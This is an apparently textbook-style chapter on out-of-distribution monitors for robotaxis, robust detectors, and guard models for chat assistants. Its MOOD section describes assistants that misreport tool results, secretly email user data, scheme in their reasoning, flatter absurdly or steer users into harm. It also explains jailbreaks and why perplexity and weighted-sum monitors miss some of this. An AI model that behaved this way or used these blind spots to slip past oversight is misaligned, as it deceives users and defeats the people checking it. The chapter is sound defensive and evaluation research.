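A company can have enough staff for the average number of alarms and still have far too few when it matters. Suppose that each of *n* cars needs help in a given minute with probability *p*. The average number of requests per minute is *np*, whether or not the cars' problems are related. But the variance is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between the requests of any two cars. For 1,000 cars and a probability of 1%, the average is 10 requests a minute. The table shows how even a small correlation widens the spread.

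| Correlation between two cars | Average requests per minute | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |

If requests were independent, more than 20 would arrive in fewer than 0.2% of minutes, so 20 workers who each take a minute to answer a request would almost always be enough. The company may not notice from its records of ordinary days that requests are correlated, because most of the correlation comes from rare events such as blackouts.

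Now suppose that a blackout affects 300 of the 1,000 cars, and each sends a request after every 10 minutes of driving. The other 700 cars still keep seven workers busy, which leaves 13 for the blackout area. Those 13 can answer 13 requests a minute, but without delays the 300 cars would send about 27. A queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest send only 13 requests a minute. At that point, 130 cars are driving and 170 are standing still. Each car drives for 10 minutes and then waits for 13 minutes.

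The queue would nearly disappear if the company had 14 more workers ready, or if each car requested help only once every 25 minutes of driving. A moderate reduction in alarms can therefore prevent most of the stops, which is a good reason for Waymo's software change. A jam also makes itself worse in ways the example leaves out. Stopped cars block other cars, which may then need help, and a worker takes longer to understand a blocked intersection than an open one.

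Familiarity monitors are especially prone to this problem because fog or low sun changes the images from every camera in a city at about the same time, and a fleet usually runs the same software in every car. The OOD check on the runway detector rejected every image under several kinds of corruption. A similar monitor in a fleet could stop all the cars in the fog within minutes. The base-rate calculation for the runway detector gives the average number of false alarms, but not whether they come one at a time or all at once.

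The event that triggers the alarms can also disable the fallback. As Smith's first explanation suggests, a power failure may disable the mobile network that connects the cars to their remote staff. The cars would then get no answers, however many workers the company had. In the Thai clinics, the poor internet connections that slowed the screening would also make it slower to send rejected images to a remote specialist.

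### A failure to stop

In June 2026, six months after the blackout, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because they might drive into closed construction zones. This was the opposite of the fault in the blackout, when cars stopped although they could probably have continued.

A robotaxi should halt when *pH* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of an error, *H* is the harm the error would cause, and *C* is the harm a halt would cause. If *H* is 1,000 times *C* on a quiet street, the car should halt when *p* is above 0.1%. During a blackout, a halted car may block an ambulance or a line of other robotaxis. If that makes *C* ten times as large, the threshold rises to 1%, so a fixed threshold can't be right in both situations. An estimate of *C* that includes only the effects on the car's own trip will be too low, because much of the harm falls on other people.

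Changing the threshold can't correct a score that ranks situations badly, though. Suppose a monitor scores a dark traffic signal 0.8 and a closed construction zone 0.3, perhaps because the zone's road surface and lane markings look normal. Any threshold low enough to stop the car at the construction zone also stops it at the dark signal. Making the cars more cautious in general would bring back the December stops and might still let the cars enter construction zones. An up-to-date map of road closures, or a reliable detector trained on barriers and cones, would address the fault more directly.

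### Choosing among fallbacks

A system with several fallbacks can try a less burdensome one first. The Indian eye clinics follow a fixed sequence. Staff take up to three photographs of each eye. If none is good enough, they give the patient drops to widen the pupils and try again. They refer the patient only if this also fails. Each step is more burdensome than the one before, and the patient can wait while the staff decide what to do next.

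A vehicle has less time, because it keeps moving while a model computes. This limits the use of a large language model, even one that might be able to work out that a fallen tree blocks one landing site but not another. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system designed for this problem.

AESOP first runs a fast distance monitor, which uses a language model to turn each observation into a point in feature space. After an alarm, AESOP uses a slower language model to assess whether the anomaly matters and which fallback to use. Meanwhile, the controller follows a path from which the vehicle can still reach every fallback, so the vehicle doesn't have to commit to a response until the slower model has finished.

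Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, can brake at 4 metres per second squared, and has to wait two seconds for the model's answer. It covers 20 metres while it waits and needs another 12.5 metres to stop. If there is a lay-by 40 metres ahead, the car can keep its speed while it waits and still stop there. If the lay-by is only 25 metres ahead, the car has to slow down as soon as the alarm sounds, or the model may choose the lay-by when the car can no longer stop there.

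Sinha and colleagues tested AESOP on problems involving drones and self-driving cars. The fast monitor detected anomalies better than GPT models that reasoned about each scene in words, even when it used a fairly small language model. A small model is useful here because the fast monitor must run constantly, while the slow stage runs only after an alarm. But an anomaly that the fast monitor misses never reaches the slow stage, so AESOP would not help if the monitor classified a closed construction zone as familiar.

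AESOP relies on fallbacks that engineers have prepared in advance. FORTRESS, which Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, looks for them during operation. While conditions are normal, models that work with images and text occasionally identify places where the vehicle could go in an emergency and list what might go wrong. After an alarm, the system quickly plans a route to one of these places, avoiding areas it classifies as dangerous. For instance, a drone might plan to land on a flat roof, away from people working there.

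Most of the slow reasoning therefore happens before the alarm. In tests by Ganai and colleagues on artificial examples and data from ANYmal, a four-legged robot, FORTRESS classified situations as safe or unsafe more accurately than slow reasoning models queried only when the problem arose. It also made navigation safer and found workable plans more often, in simulation and on a real drone.

Both designs would suit a robotaxi at a dark traffic signal better than a choice between crossing and waiting in the lane. The car could turn off before the intersection, or park at the kerb and wait for an answer there. If the cars were parked, a backlog of requests would disrupt other traffic much less, even if passengers had to wait just as long.

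However, a rule for choosing where to stop can work for one vehicle and still fail when a whole fleet follows it. If 170 cars in a blackout all head for the nearest free kerb, many will find it occupied, and the cars behind them may be unable to get past. To avoid this, each car needs information about where the others are going and a way to reserve space. If that information comes over the mobile network, each car also needs a fallback that works without the network.

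## Deliberate evasion and forced halts

Fog and power failures trigger alarms by accident, but an attacker can choose inputs to defeat the monitor. In an evasion, the attacker makes an unfamiliar input pass as familiar, so the system continues when it should stop. In a forced halt, the attacker triggers the alarm with a familiar input, so the system stops when it could have continued.

Protecting a monitor against evasion can make forced halts easier, and vice versa. Suppose an adversary can move any input's score up or down by at most Δ. A monitor with threshold λ then resists evasion only for unfamiliar inputs that score at least λ + Δ, and resists forced halts only for familiar inputs that score below λ − Δ. With the sign reader's threshold of 0.65 and a Δ of 0.3, an adversary can raise the faded give-way sign's score from 0.40 to 0.70, which stops the car, or lower the blurred stop sign's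 score from 0.70 to 0.40, which lets it pass. Raising the threshold above 0.70 would protect the give-way sign but leave more unfamiliar signs open to evasion. To resist both attacks on all inputs, unfamiliar inputs must score at least 2Δ higher than familiar ones.

### Cones on robotaxis

In July 2023, Safe Street Rebel, an activist group opposed to the expansion of Waymo's and Cruise's services in San Francisco, posted a video showing that a traffic cone on the hood immobilises a driverless taxi (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). According to Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023), a car stays frozen until someone removes the cone, and the group had stopped cars this way dozens of times in a few months. Mission Local accompanied four members on bicycles one Saturday night, and they reached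 their third and last car about 70 minutes after gathering.

Waymo called the protests "vandalism", according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*. The report also includes a post in which the group celebrated two Cruise cars that had stalled at opposite ends of a block, trapping drivers between them.

The cars may have stopped because of a simple rule about obstacles, without measuring familiarity. Stopping is also a reasonable response to an object on the hood, so a more accurate monitor might not have prevented these halts. These halts still show that someone who causes them on purpose can choose where they do the most harm, so a company that estimates this harm from ordinary stops will underestimate it.

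### How far the scores fall

Much smaller changes can mislead a monitor that reads camera images. Researchers usually test this by letting each pixel change by at most a radius ε, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A program then searches within that limit for the version of the image with the most misleading score. Detectors that do well on ordinary unfamiliar images often do far worse on images optimised to mislead them.

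Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, measured the two aims separately. Their defence, ROSS, makes 25 copies of the input, each with random noise added, and computes an ordinary score for each copy. It combines the median of these scores with their spread, since scores tend to vary more around unfamiliar images. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, averaged over six unfamiliar sets.

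| Radius | Forced halt: softmax confidence | Forced halt: with ROSS | Evasion: softmax confidence | Evasion: with ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.684 | 0.777 | 0.578 | 0.777 |
| 4/255 | 0.487 | 0.697 | 0.251 | 0.700 |
| 8/255 | 0.279 | 0.523 | 0.038 | 0.527 |

In the OpenOOD benchmark, softmax confidence had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.91 on unaltered images of the same kinds. At a radius of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, an altered unfamiliar image scored as more familiar than a real CIFAR-10 photograph in 96% of pairs. ROSS helped against both aims, but at that radius it was barely better than guessing. The optimisation targeted the underlying score rather than the complete defence, so an adversary who knew about ROSS might do better than these figures suggest.

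Figures reported for some other defences are much higher. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, included altered images when training their network. Under one standard optimisation method, the plain Mahalanobis distance's AUROC fell from 0.968 to 0.736, while their defence's fell from 0.958 to 0.947. In factory inspection, where a monitor compares products with a few normal examples, *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports that figures fell from above 0.75 to between 0.21 and 0.34. With four normal examples, the paper's defence brought them back to between 0.59 and 0.76 on three datasets.

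Such results depend on how hard the testers searched. Li and colleagues gave each search ten steps, while some other researchers use 500 and restart several times. A stronger search can overturn a result. ATOM's developers reported that their defence had near-perfect detection under attack, but a later test measured an AUROC of 0.086 on images of house numbers, even though it used a smaller radius than ATOM was trained for.

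Some tests, such as those in *TriScore* (2026), use images optimised to fool the classifier rather than the detector. TriScore's detector had the best AUROC in 27 of 40 combinations of attack and network. This is useful evidence about altered images in general, but an adversary trying to get past a monitor would take the monitor into account.

### Interval bound propagation

A certificate proves that no harmful alteration exists within a stated radius, which a failed search can't do. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced a training method called GOOD that produces such certificates for unfamiliar images. The monitor's score is again based on softmax confidence, and the certificate gives an upper limit on how confident the network can become anywhere in a small neighbourhood of the image.

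The limit comes from interval bound propagation, which calculates with ranges of values. Cheng used the same kind of calculation to widen the boxes around a network's activations.

Take a neuron that computes 3*x* − 2*y* from two pixels and replaces a negative result with zero. The pixels are *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0.4, so its normal output is 0.7. With a radius of 0.01, the calculation goes as follows:

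1. The first pixel can lie anywhere between 0.49 and 0.51, and the second between 0.39 and 0.41.
2. The output is largest when *x* is as high and *y* as low as possible: 3 × 0.51 − 2 × 0.39 = 0.75.
3. It is smallest in the opposite case: 3 × 0.49 − 2 × 0.41 = 0.65.
4. Both results are positive, so the neuron passes on the interval from 0.65 to 0.75.

The next layer treats this interval as its input and repeats the calculation. In general, if input *j* lies between *l*ⱼ and *u*ⱼ and has weight *w*ⱼ, the neuron's upper bound is

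max(0, Σⱼ [max(*w*ⱼ, 0) *u*ⱼ + min(*w*ⱼ, 0) *l*ⱼ] + *b*),

where *b* is the neuron's constant term. Swapping *l*ⱼ and *u*ⱼ gives the lower bound.

For each pair of classes, the method bounds how far one class's raw value at the last layer can exceed the other's. If *d*ₖₗ is the bound for class *k* over class *l*, the softmax confidence in class *k* is at most 1/Σₗ exp(−*d*ₖₗ). With ten classes, if no raw value can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence in any class is at most 1/(1 + 9*e*⁻¹), or 23%. If the differences can reach 5, the limit rises to 94%, which is almost useless.

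The bounds are always valid but can be loose, because the method ignores how neurons depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both compute the value above, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but the method only bounds it between −0.1 and 0.1. This looseness builds up from layer to layer, so GOOD needs fairly shallow networks.

### What GOOD guarantees

GOOD trains the classifier on its normal task while lowering the upper bound on its confidence around a large collection of other photographs. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf and colleagues used a radius of 0.01, which allows hardly visible changes of up to about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in a normal digital image. In one example, the certificate shows that no alteration of a chimpanzee photograph within this radius can raise the confidence in any class to 22.7%. With ten classes,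 the highest class confidence is always at least 10%.

The guarantees were strongest when the familiar images looked very different from the rest. For a network trained on house numbers, no alteration of CIFAR-10 photographs within a radius as large as 0.03 could bring the AUROC below 0.981. The network's accuracy was 96.3%, slightly higher than with ordinary training.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, the full method had an AUROC of 0.700 on unaltered images, compared with 0.843 for ordinary training. Some of the training photographs used as unfamiliar examples showed CIFAR-10 classes, so forcing low confidence on them also lowered confidence on real CIFAR-10 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the bound only to the 80% of the unfamiliar training photographs where it was easiest to lower. This version, GOOD80, had an AUROC of 0.856 on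 unaltered images, with a guarantee of 0.423. Outlier Exposure, which trains for low confidence on unfamiliar photographs without considering alterations, reached 0.924 on unaltered images but had no guarantee.

A good result on ordinary images also doesn't imply a good guarantee. A digit-reading network trained with the full method, without any letters, separated digits from handwritten letters with an AUROC of 0.990, but its guaranteed AUROC at a radius of 0.3 was only 0.033.

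### ProoD

The successor to GOOD moves the guarantee into a separate network. In Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, the method is called ProoD. A small network, the discriminator, estimates the probability *q*(*x*) that an image is familiar. A normal classifier of any design gives a probability *c*ₖ(*x*) for each of the *K* classes. ProoD combines them as

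*p*ₖ(*x*) = *q*(*x*) *c*ₖ(*x*) + (1 − *q*(*x*))/*K*.

When the discriminator classifies an image as unfamiliar, *q* is low and every class gets a probability close to 1/*K*, however confident the classifier is. With ten classes, if interval bounds show that *q* stays below 0.2 throughout the neighbourhood, the final confidence can't exceed 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 28%. Only the discriminator has to be shallow, so the classifier keeps its accuracy.

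Meinke and colleagues compared the methods using CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one. They retrained GOOD80 on the same unfamiliar photographs as ProoD. The radius is again 0.01, and the last three columns are AUROCs.

| Method | Accuracy | Unaltered images | Worst result found by search | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0.003 | 0 |
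| Outlier Exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
| GOOD80 | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

The true worst case lies between the last two columns. For ProoD, the two values are nearly equal, so the interval bounds are tight and a stronger search could make the result only slightly worse. For GOOD80, the true value could be anywhere from 0.434 to 0.768, so it may be more robust than ProoD in practice, but it loses more than seven percentage points of accuracy on familiar images.

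ProoD also corrects the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for inputs far from the training data. All the weights in the discriminator's last layer are negative, so under a mild condition *q* approaches zero and the confidence approaches 1/*K* as an input is scaled up.

However, ProoD is weak at the thresholds a safety device would use, which these AUROCs don't show. When the threshold accepts 95% of familiar photographs, ProoD lets through 9.1% of unaltered house numbers, and all of them once they have been optimised within the radius. The AUROC can still be 0.53 because about half of the familiar photographs have higher confidence than a typical altered house number, but the threshold has to be low enough to accept nearly all the familiar ones.

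This is partly because Meinke and colleagues adjust the discriminator. Its training treats familiar and unfamiliar images as equally common, which makes *q* too low on many familiar images. To restore normal detection, they add a constant of 3 to its raw output for CIFAR-10, which multiplies the odds that an image is familiar by *e*³, or about 20. A bound of 0.2 on *q* then becomes 0.83, and the limit on the final confidence rises from 28% to 85%. The adjustment makes the monitor more useful on ordinary images but leaves the guarantee too weak for a practical threshold. They leave stronger bounds of this kind to future work.

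The certificates also cover only small changes to each pixel, not a sticker on a sign or a different camera angle. They apply only around unfamiliar images, so they don't protect against forced halts.

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses a network's behaviour under random noise to derive a different kind of certificate, which covers changes up to a given total size instead of a given size per pixel. The method works with any existing classifier. Combined with a denoising model and a certified discriminator, it improved robust detection by around 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100 over earlier approaches.

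### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives engineers a way to judge, without a certificate, whether a detector's claimed robustness to alterations of familiar images is plausible.

Here a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance *e* for an image *x* if it labels *x* correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within *e*. Tramèr proves that any such detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at distance *e*/2.

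The new classifier runs the detector on the image it receives, *x*′. If the detector accepts *x*′, the classifier returns the detector's label. Otherwise it searches all images within *e*/2 of *x*′ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that image.

Suppose *x*′ is an altered version of *x* within *e*/2 of it. If the detector accepts *x*′, the label is correct, because *x*′ is within *e* of *x*. If the detector rejects *x*′, the search must succeed, because *x* is within *e*/2 of *x*′ and the detector accepts *x*. The search may find a different image *z*, but *z* is at most *e*/2 + *e*/2 = *e* from *x*. The detector must therefore either reject *z* or label it correctly, and it accepted *z*, so the label is correct.

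Error-correcting codes have the same property. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because two flips can't turn one codeword into the other. It can correct only one, by choosing the nearer codeword.

Conversely, one can turn a classifier robust at *e*/2 into a detector robust at *e* by rejecting an image whenever the classifier gives a different label to some image within *e*/2 of it. The two tasks are therefore equally hard, apart from computing time and the factor of two.

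### Doubtful claims and open questions

The search in this proof is impractical because there is no efficient way to find an accepted image for a neural network or to establish that none exists. But the construction needs no more training data, and Tramèr argues that data, more than computing time, seems to limit the robustness of current classifiers. A detector that implies a classifier far more robust than any known one therefore deserves suspicion, even if that classifier would be too slow to use.

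Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the reported results for 12 of them implied robustness far beyond that of the best classifiers of the time. For example, the results for the Mahalanobis monitor of Lee and colleagues implied at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images altered by up to 10/255, while the best classifier reached 59%. Another detector was claimed to be robust to changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit, even though changes that large can turn one digit into another.

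Most of the detectors had been tested only on a fixed set of altered images that were not adapted to the detector. The certified results available then, which don't depend on any search, fitted the theorem well. The best certified classifier was correct on 39% of images at a radius of 4/255, and the best certified detector reached 37% at twice that radius.

The theorem doesn't prove that any particular claim is false, because a detector might contain a breakthrough in classification, or someone might find a way to turn extra computing time into robustness. The proof doesn't cover stickers and other patches, because their size is usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels they cover, and this measure doesn't satisfy the rule that two distances of *e*/2 add up to at most *e*. It also doesn't cover GOOD and ProoD, which concern images that have no correct label. This helps explain how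 ProoD can offer guarantees without losing accuracy.

The definition of robustness also matters for forced halts. A detector that rejects every altered version of a familiar image counts as robust, even though anyone able to alter an image could use it to halt the system. A system required to accept and correctly label every altered version within *e* must be a robust classifier at the full distance *e*. By this standard, preventing forced halts is harder than preventing misclassification when the system may reject inputs.

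### Where nobody is trying to fool the monitor

Weather, dust and worn sensors change images in ways that do not depend on the monitor's score. Suppose a monitor misses one in a billion small alterations of an unfamiliar scene. At ten images a second, random noise would produce such an alteration about once every three years of continuous operation, and a single missed image would rarely matter. But an adversary who can search for these alterations may find one in seconds.

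A monitor that fails against an adversary can therefore still be useful against accidents, and defences can reduce performance when there is no adversary. On unaltered images, the plain Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than the defence of Li and colleagues. The loss was much larger when Meinke and colleagues retrained ATOM on CIFAR-100: it classified 68% of images correctly, compared with 77% for an ordinary network.

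For the eye-screening tool, accidents are the main concern, because the nurse and the patient both want a usable photograph. The same is probably true of a camera that watches for runways. But some people want to stop robotaxis, and some users of chat services want to get around the safeguards. People can also evade monitors that read a language model's activations. Operators can reduce the risk by controlling who has access to the sensors and their data. This is much easier in a clinic than on a public street, where anyone can walk up to the car.

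## Chat assistants: flagging conversations unlike the training data

Developers of chat assistants often run a guard model beside the assistant. A guard model is a classifier, usually itself a language model, trained on labelled conversations to classify new ones as safe or unsafe. Like the sign reader, it can give a confident answer about a conversation unlike its training data. A familiarity monitor could flag such conversations.

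The developer first has to decide what counts as familiar. The assistant's own training data is an impractical reference. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* that this data is often secret and too large to compute even an average feature vector from, while a small sample can easily be biased. Researchers therefore choose a smaller reference set, and two studies that did so had different results across languages. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that out-of-distribution detectors somewhat improved the performance of guard models, but that one detector flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) reported in *Trust the Typical* that a detector trained only on safe English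 prompts worked almost equally well in 15 languages.

### Seven kinds of misbehaviour left out of training

The training data of existing guard models covers so many kinds of misbehaviour that it is hard to find a new one to test them on. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a narrow set of 85,164 conversations. They took the users' prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset, and had a language model write replies with varying degrees of harmful intent. A second model scored the replies for harm, and the labels came from those scores. The researchers then tested the guard models on seven kinds of misbehaviour that they had left out of the training set. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

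Four of the test sets have unfamiliar prompts. In the jailbreak set, the user disguises a harmful request, for example by encoding it. In two sets, the assistant can use software tools and either misreports what happened, for example by announcing a new playlist after the tool returned an error, or secretly uses a tool, for example to email the user's data to someone. In the fourth set, the assistant writes code with security flaws.

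The other three sets pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar replies, in which the assistant plans harm in its written reasoning (scheming), flatters the user absurdly (extreme sycophancy), or subtly steers the user into harmful behaviour (controlling).

The researchers had a language model search samples of the training set to check that these behaviours were missing from it. The model reported matches in at most 3% of conversations for six of the behaviours and in 7.8% for controlling. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to the language model's mistakes. But controlling was also the behaviour their guard model caught most often, so it may have been less new than the others.

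### Perplexity, activations and a weighted sum

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text of *T* tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | earlier tokens)).

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the safe training conversations, so other kinds of conversation should have higher perplexity under that model. If the model gave every token in a conversation a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4.

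Perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide a short anomaly. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens with a probability of 1/4 each. If five of them had a probability of 1/1,000 instead, the perplexity would rise only from 4 to 4.6. If half of them had a probability of 1/20, it would rise to 8.9. Perplexity helped the guard model detect extreme flattery, which runs through a whole reply, but not false claims that a playlist exists, which take a few ordinary words.

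The other main detector uses the Mahalanobis distance. Feng and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to the guard model's last-layer activations on safe conversations, taken at the final token. They then combined each detector with the guard model:

combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score.

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on unsafe conversations of the familiar kinds, and set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. They didn't use the seven held-out behaviours to make either choice.

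A weighted sum can miss conversations for which one of the two scores is high. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the threshold is 1. A conversation with a guard score of −1 and an OOD score of 5 gets 1.5, so the monitor flags it. If the guard score were −6, indicating higher confidence that the conversation is safe, the total would be −3.5 and the conversation would pass, although it is just as unfamiliar.

### What the combination caught

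The table gives recall at a 1% false alarm rate for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | Five guard models | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
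| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding both detectors raised average recall across familiar and held-out behaviours from 38.8% to 45.7%. For the seven held-out behaviours alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. With the threshold set for a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the overall gain shrank from about 7 points to 2.

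The ensemble of five guard models used the highest of their five scores, so one high score was enough to flag a conversation. It did slightly worse than a single guard model because the members' outputs were highly correlated, the same weakness that Abe and colleagues found in image classifiers.

A monitor that flagged 1% of conversations at random would catch 1% of each kind. The guard model did no better than this on insecure code, and adding both detectors didn't help. The weighted sum may be part of the reason, since a guard model that was very confident the code was safe could outweigh the detectors. The Mahalanobis distance can also respond to the presence of code, but a security flaw may be a small detail in an otherwise normal program.

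### Larger models and more kinds of failure

Feng and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter one without detectors. They conclude that OOD detection can help more than a twentyfold increase in model size.

The comparison may understate what a large guard model can do. In the Gemma family, the average for the guard model with both detectors fell from 45.7% at 9 billion parameters to 40.8% at 27 billion. The researchers suspect that the largest model was poorly trained, because they used the same training settings for every size. The large Qwen model could have had the same problem, since it caught 24.8% of scheming cases while the smallest Qwen model caught 35.8%.

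A developer can also train the guard model on more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues tried this by adding six of the seven behaviours to the training set and testing on the seventh. With Gemma 2 9B, recall on scheming rose from 37% to 82%, well above the OOD detectors' 51%. Recall on hidden tool use rose from 3% to 41%, though partly because the training data included a similar set about tools. The OOD detectors did better on jailbreaks, with 70% recall compared to the guard model's 61%. Recall on insecure code rose only from 0% to 2%.

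The extra training gave an average recall of 52% over the seven behaviours, compared with 39% for the OOD detectors. So a developer who knows of more failures should probably start by adding them to the training set, and use an OOD detector for failures nobody has thought of.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

To measure how often the guard model flags safe conversations, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 of them into Swahili. The model flagged 98.4% of the translations when it used the Mahalanobis distance and 10.9% when it used perplexity.

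The guard model alone flagged none of the Swahili conversations, but this doesn't show that it can tell harmful Swahili conversations from harmless ones. The benchmark has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so a guard model that classified everything in Swahili as safe would get the same result.

Even a small share of safe conversations unlike the reference set can cause most of the false alarms. Suppose 200 of 10,000 safe conversations are in a language missing from the reference set. The Mahalanobis monitor would flag about 197 of them and 98 of the other 9,800. The overall false alarm rate would be about 3% instead of 1%, and two thirds of the false alarms would affect speakers of that language.

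Once the researchers knew about the problem, they reduced it by adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference set, which widened the Gaussian in the direction where Swahili differs from English. The false alarm rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, still far above the 1% target, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. The remedy covers only the languages and topics that someone has noticed. Developers also have to check that the examples they add are harmless, or the monitor will learn to accept an attack.

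### Learning only from safe prompts

Ganguly and colleagues built a detector called T3 without using harmful examples. For their main tests, they trained it on about 40,000 safe prompts from public datasets. Three embedding models each convert a prompt into a vector of length 1, placing prompts with similar meanings near each other.

For each embedding, T3 uses nearest neighbours to compute four features that describe how the safe reference prompts and the new prompts overlap. It draws a ball around each reference prompt that reaches to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the other reference prompts, and does the same for each new prompt among the other new prompts.

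For example, suppose *k* is 1 and the reference prompts lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, so each ball has radius 1. New prompts arrive at 1.4, 2.6 and 6. The last column shows what happens if a fourth new prompt arrives at 6.5.

| Feature | Prompt at 1.4 | Prompt at 6 | Prompt at 6, with another at 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: 1 if the prompt is in any reference ball | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Density: share of reference balls that contain the prompt, divided by *k* | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
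| Recall: share of reference prompts in the new prompt's ball | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Coverage: 1 if any reference prompt is in the new prompt's ball | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Precision and recall have special meanings here. With three embeddings, each prompt gets 12 numbers. T3 learns which combinations are normal for safe prompts, using either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe data. The paper's name refers to the typical set, the region where nearly all samples from a distribution lie.

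The prompt at 6 looks stranger when a similar one arrives with it, because its ball shrinks until no reference prompt is inside. Removing recall and coverage, the two features that depend on the other new prompts, raised the reported error rate from below 2% to between 21% and 35% on four test sets. Harmful prompts are usually much rarer in real use than in a benchmark, so a harmful prompt may arrive with few others like it, and T3 could then do worse than its published results.

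### Reading the false alarm rates

The table compares T3, in the version with the support vector machine, with DuoGuard, a small guard model.

| Harmful texts | T3: AUROC | T3: FPR95 | DuoGuard: AUROC | DuoGuard: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% | 0.827 | 75.2% |
| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 0.958 | 17.3% | 0.824 | 93.3% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.810 | 58.5% | 0.801 | 95.5% |
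| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 0.608 | 87.6% | 0.853 | 80.6% |

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of safe prompts that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of harmful ones. Their figures seem instead to measure the share of harmful prompts that it misses when it accepts 95% of safe ones. In one test, T3 has an FPR95 of 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts. A share of the 250 safe prompts would have to be a multiple of 0.4%. In another test, the reported 22.17% matches 133 of the 600 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones.

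So the figures are probably the share of harmful texts that T3 misses when it rejects 5% of safe ones. Catching 98% of the offensive posts at that rate is still very good. But a 5% false alarm rate is five times the rate in the main MOOD results, and on BeaverTails T3 would miss most of the harmful questions.

The 37-fold improvement that the paper claims for T3 on OffensEval is relative to DuoGuard. Perspective API, a commercial service that scores toxic text, had an FPR95 of 51.7% on OffensEval. On another set of online comments, it did slightly better than T3 (14.1% versus 17.2%).

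### Fifteen languages and seemingly harmful prompts

T3's results hardly varied between languages. On one set of toxic prompts, its AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982 in each of 14 languages. The Gaussian version had similar results on a second set, which added Arabic. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content looks unusual in the same way in every language.

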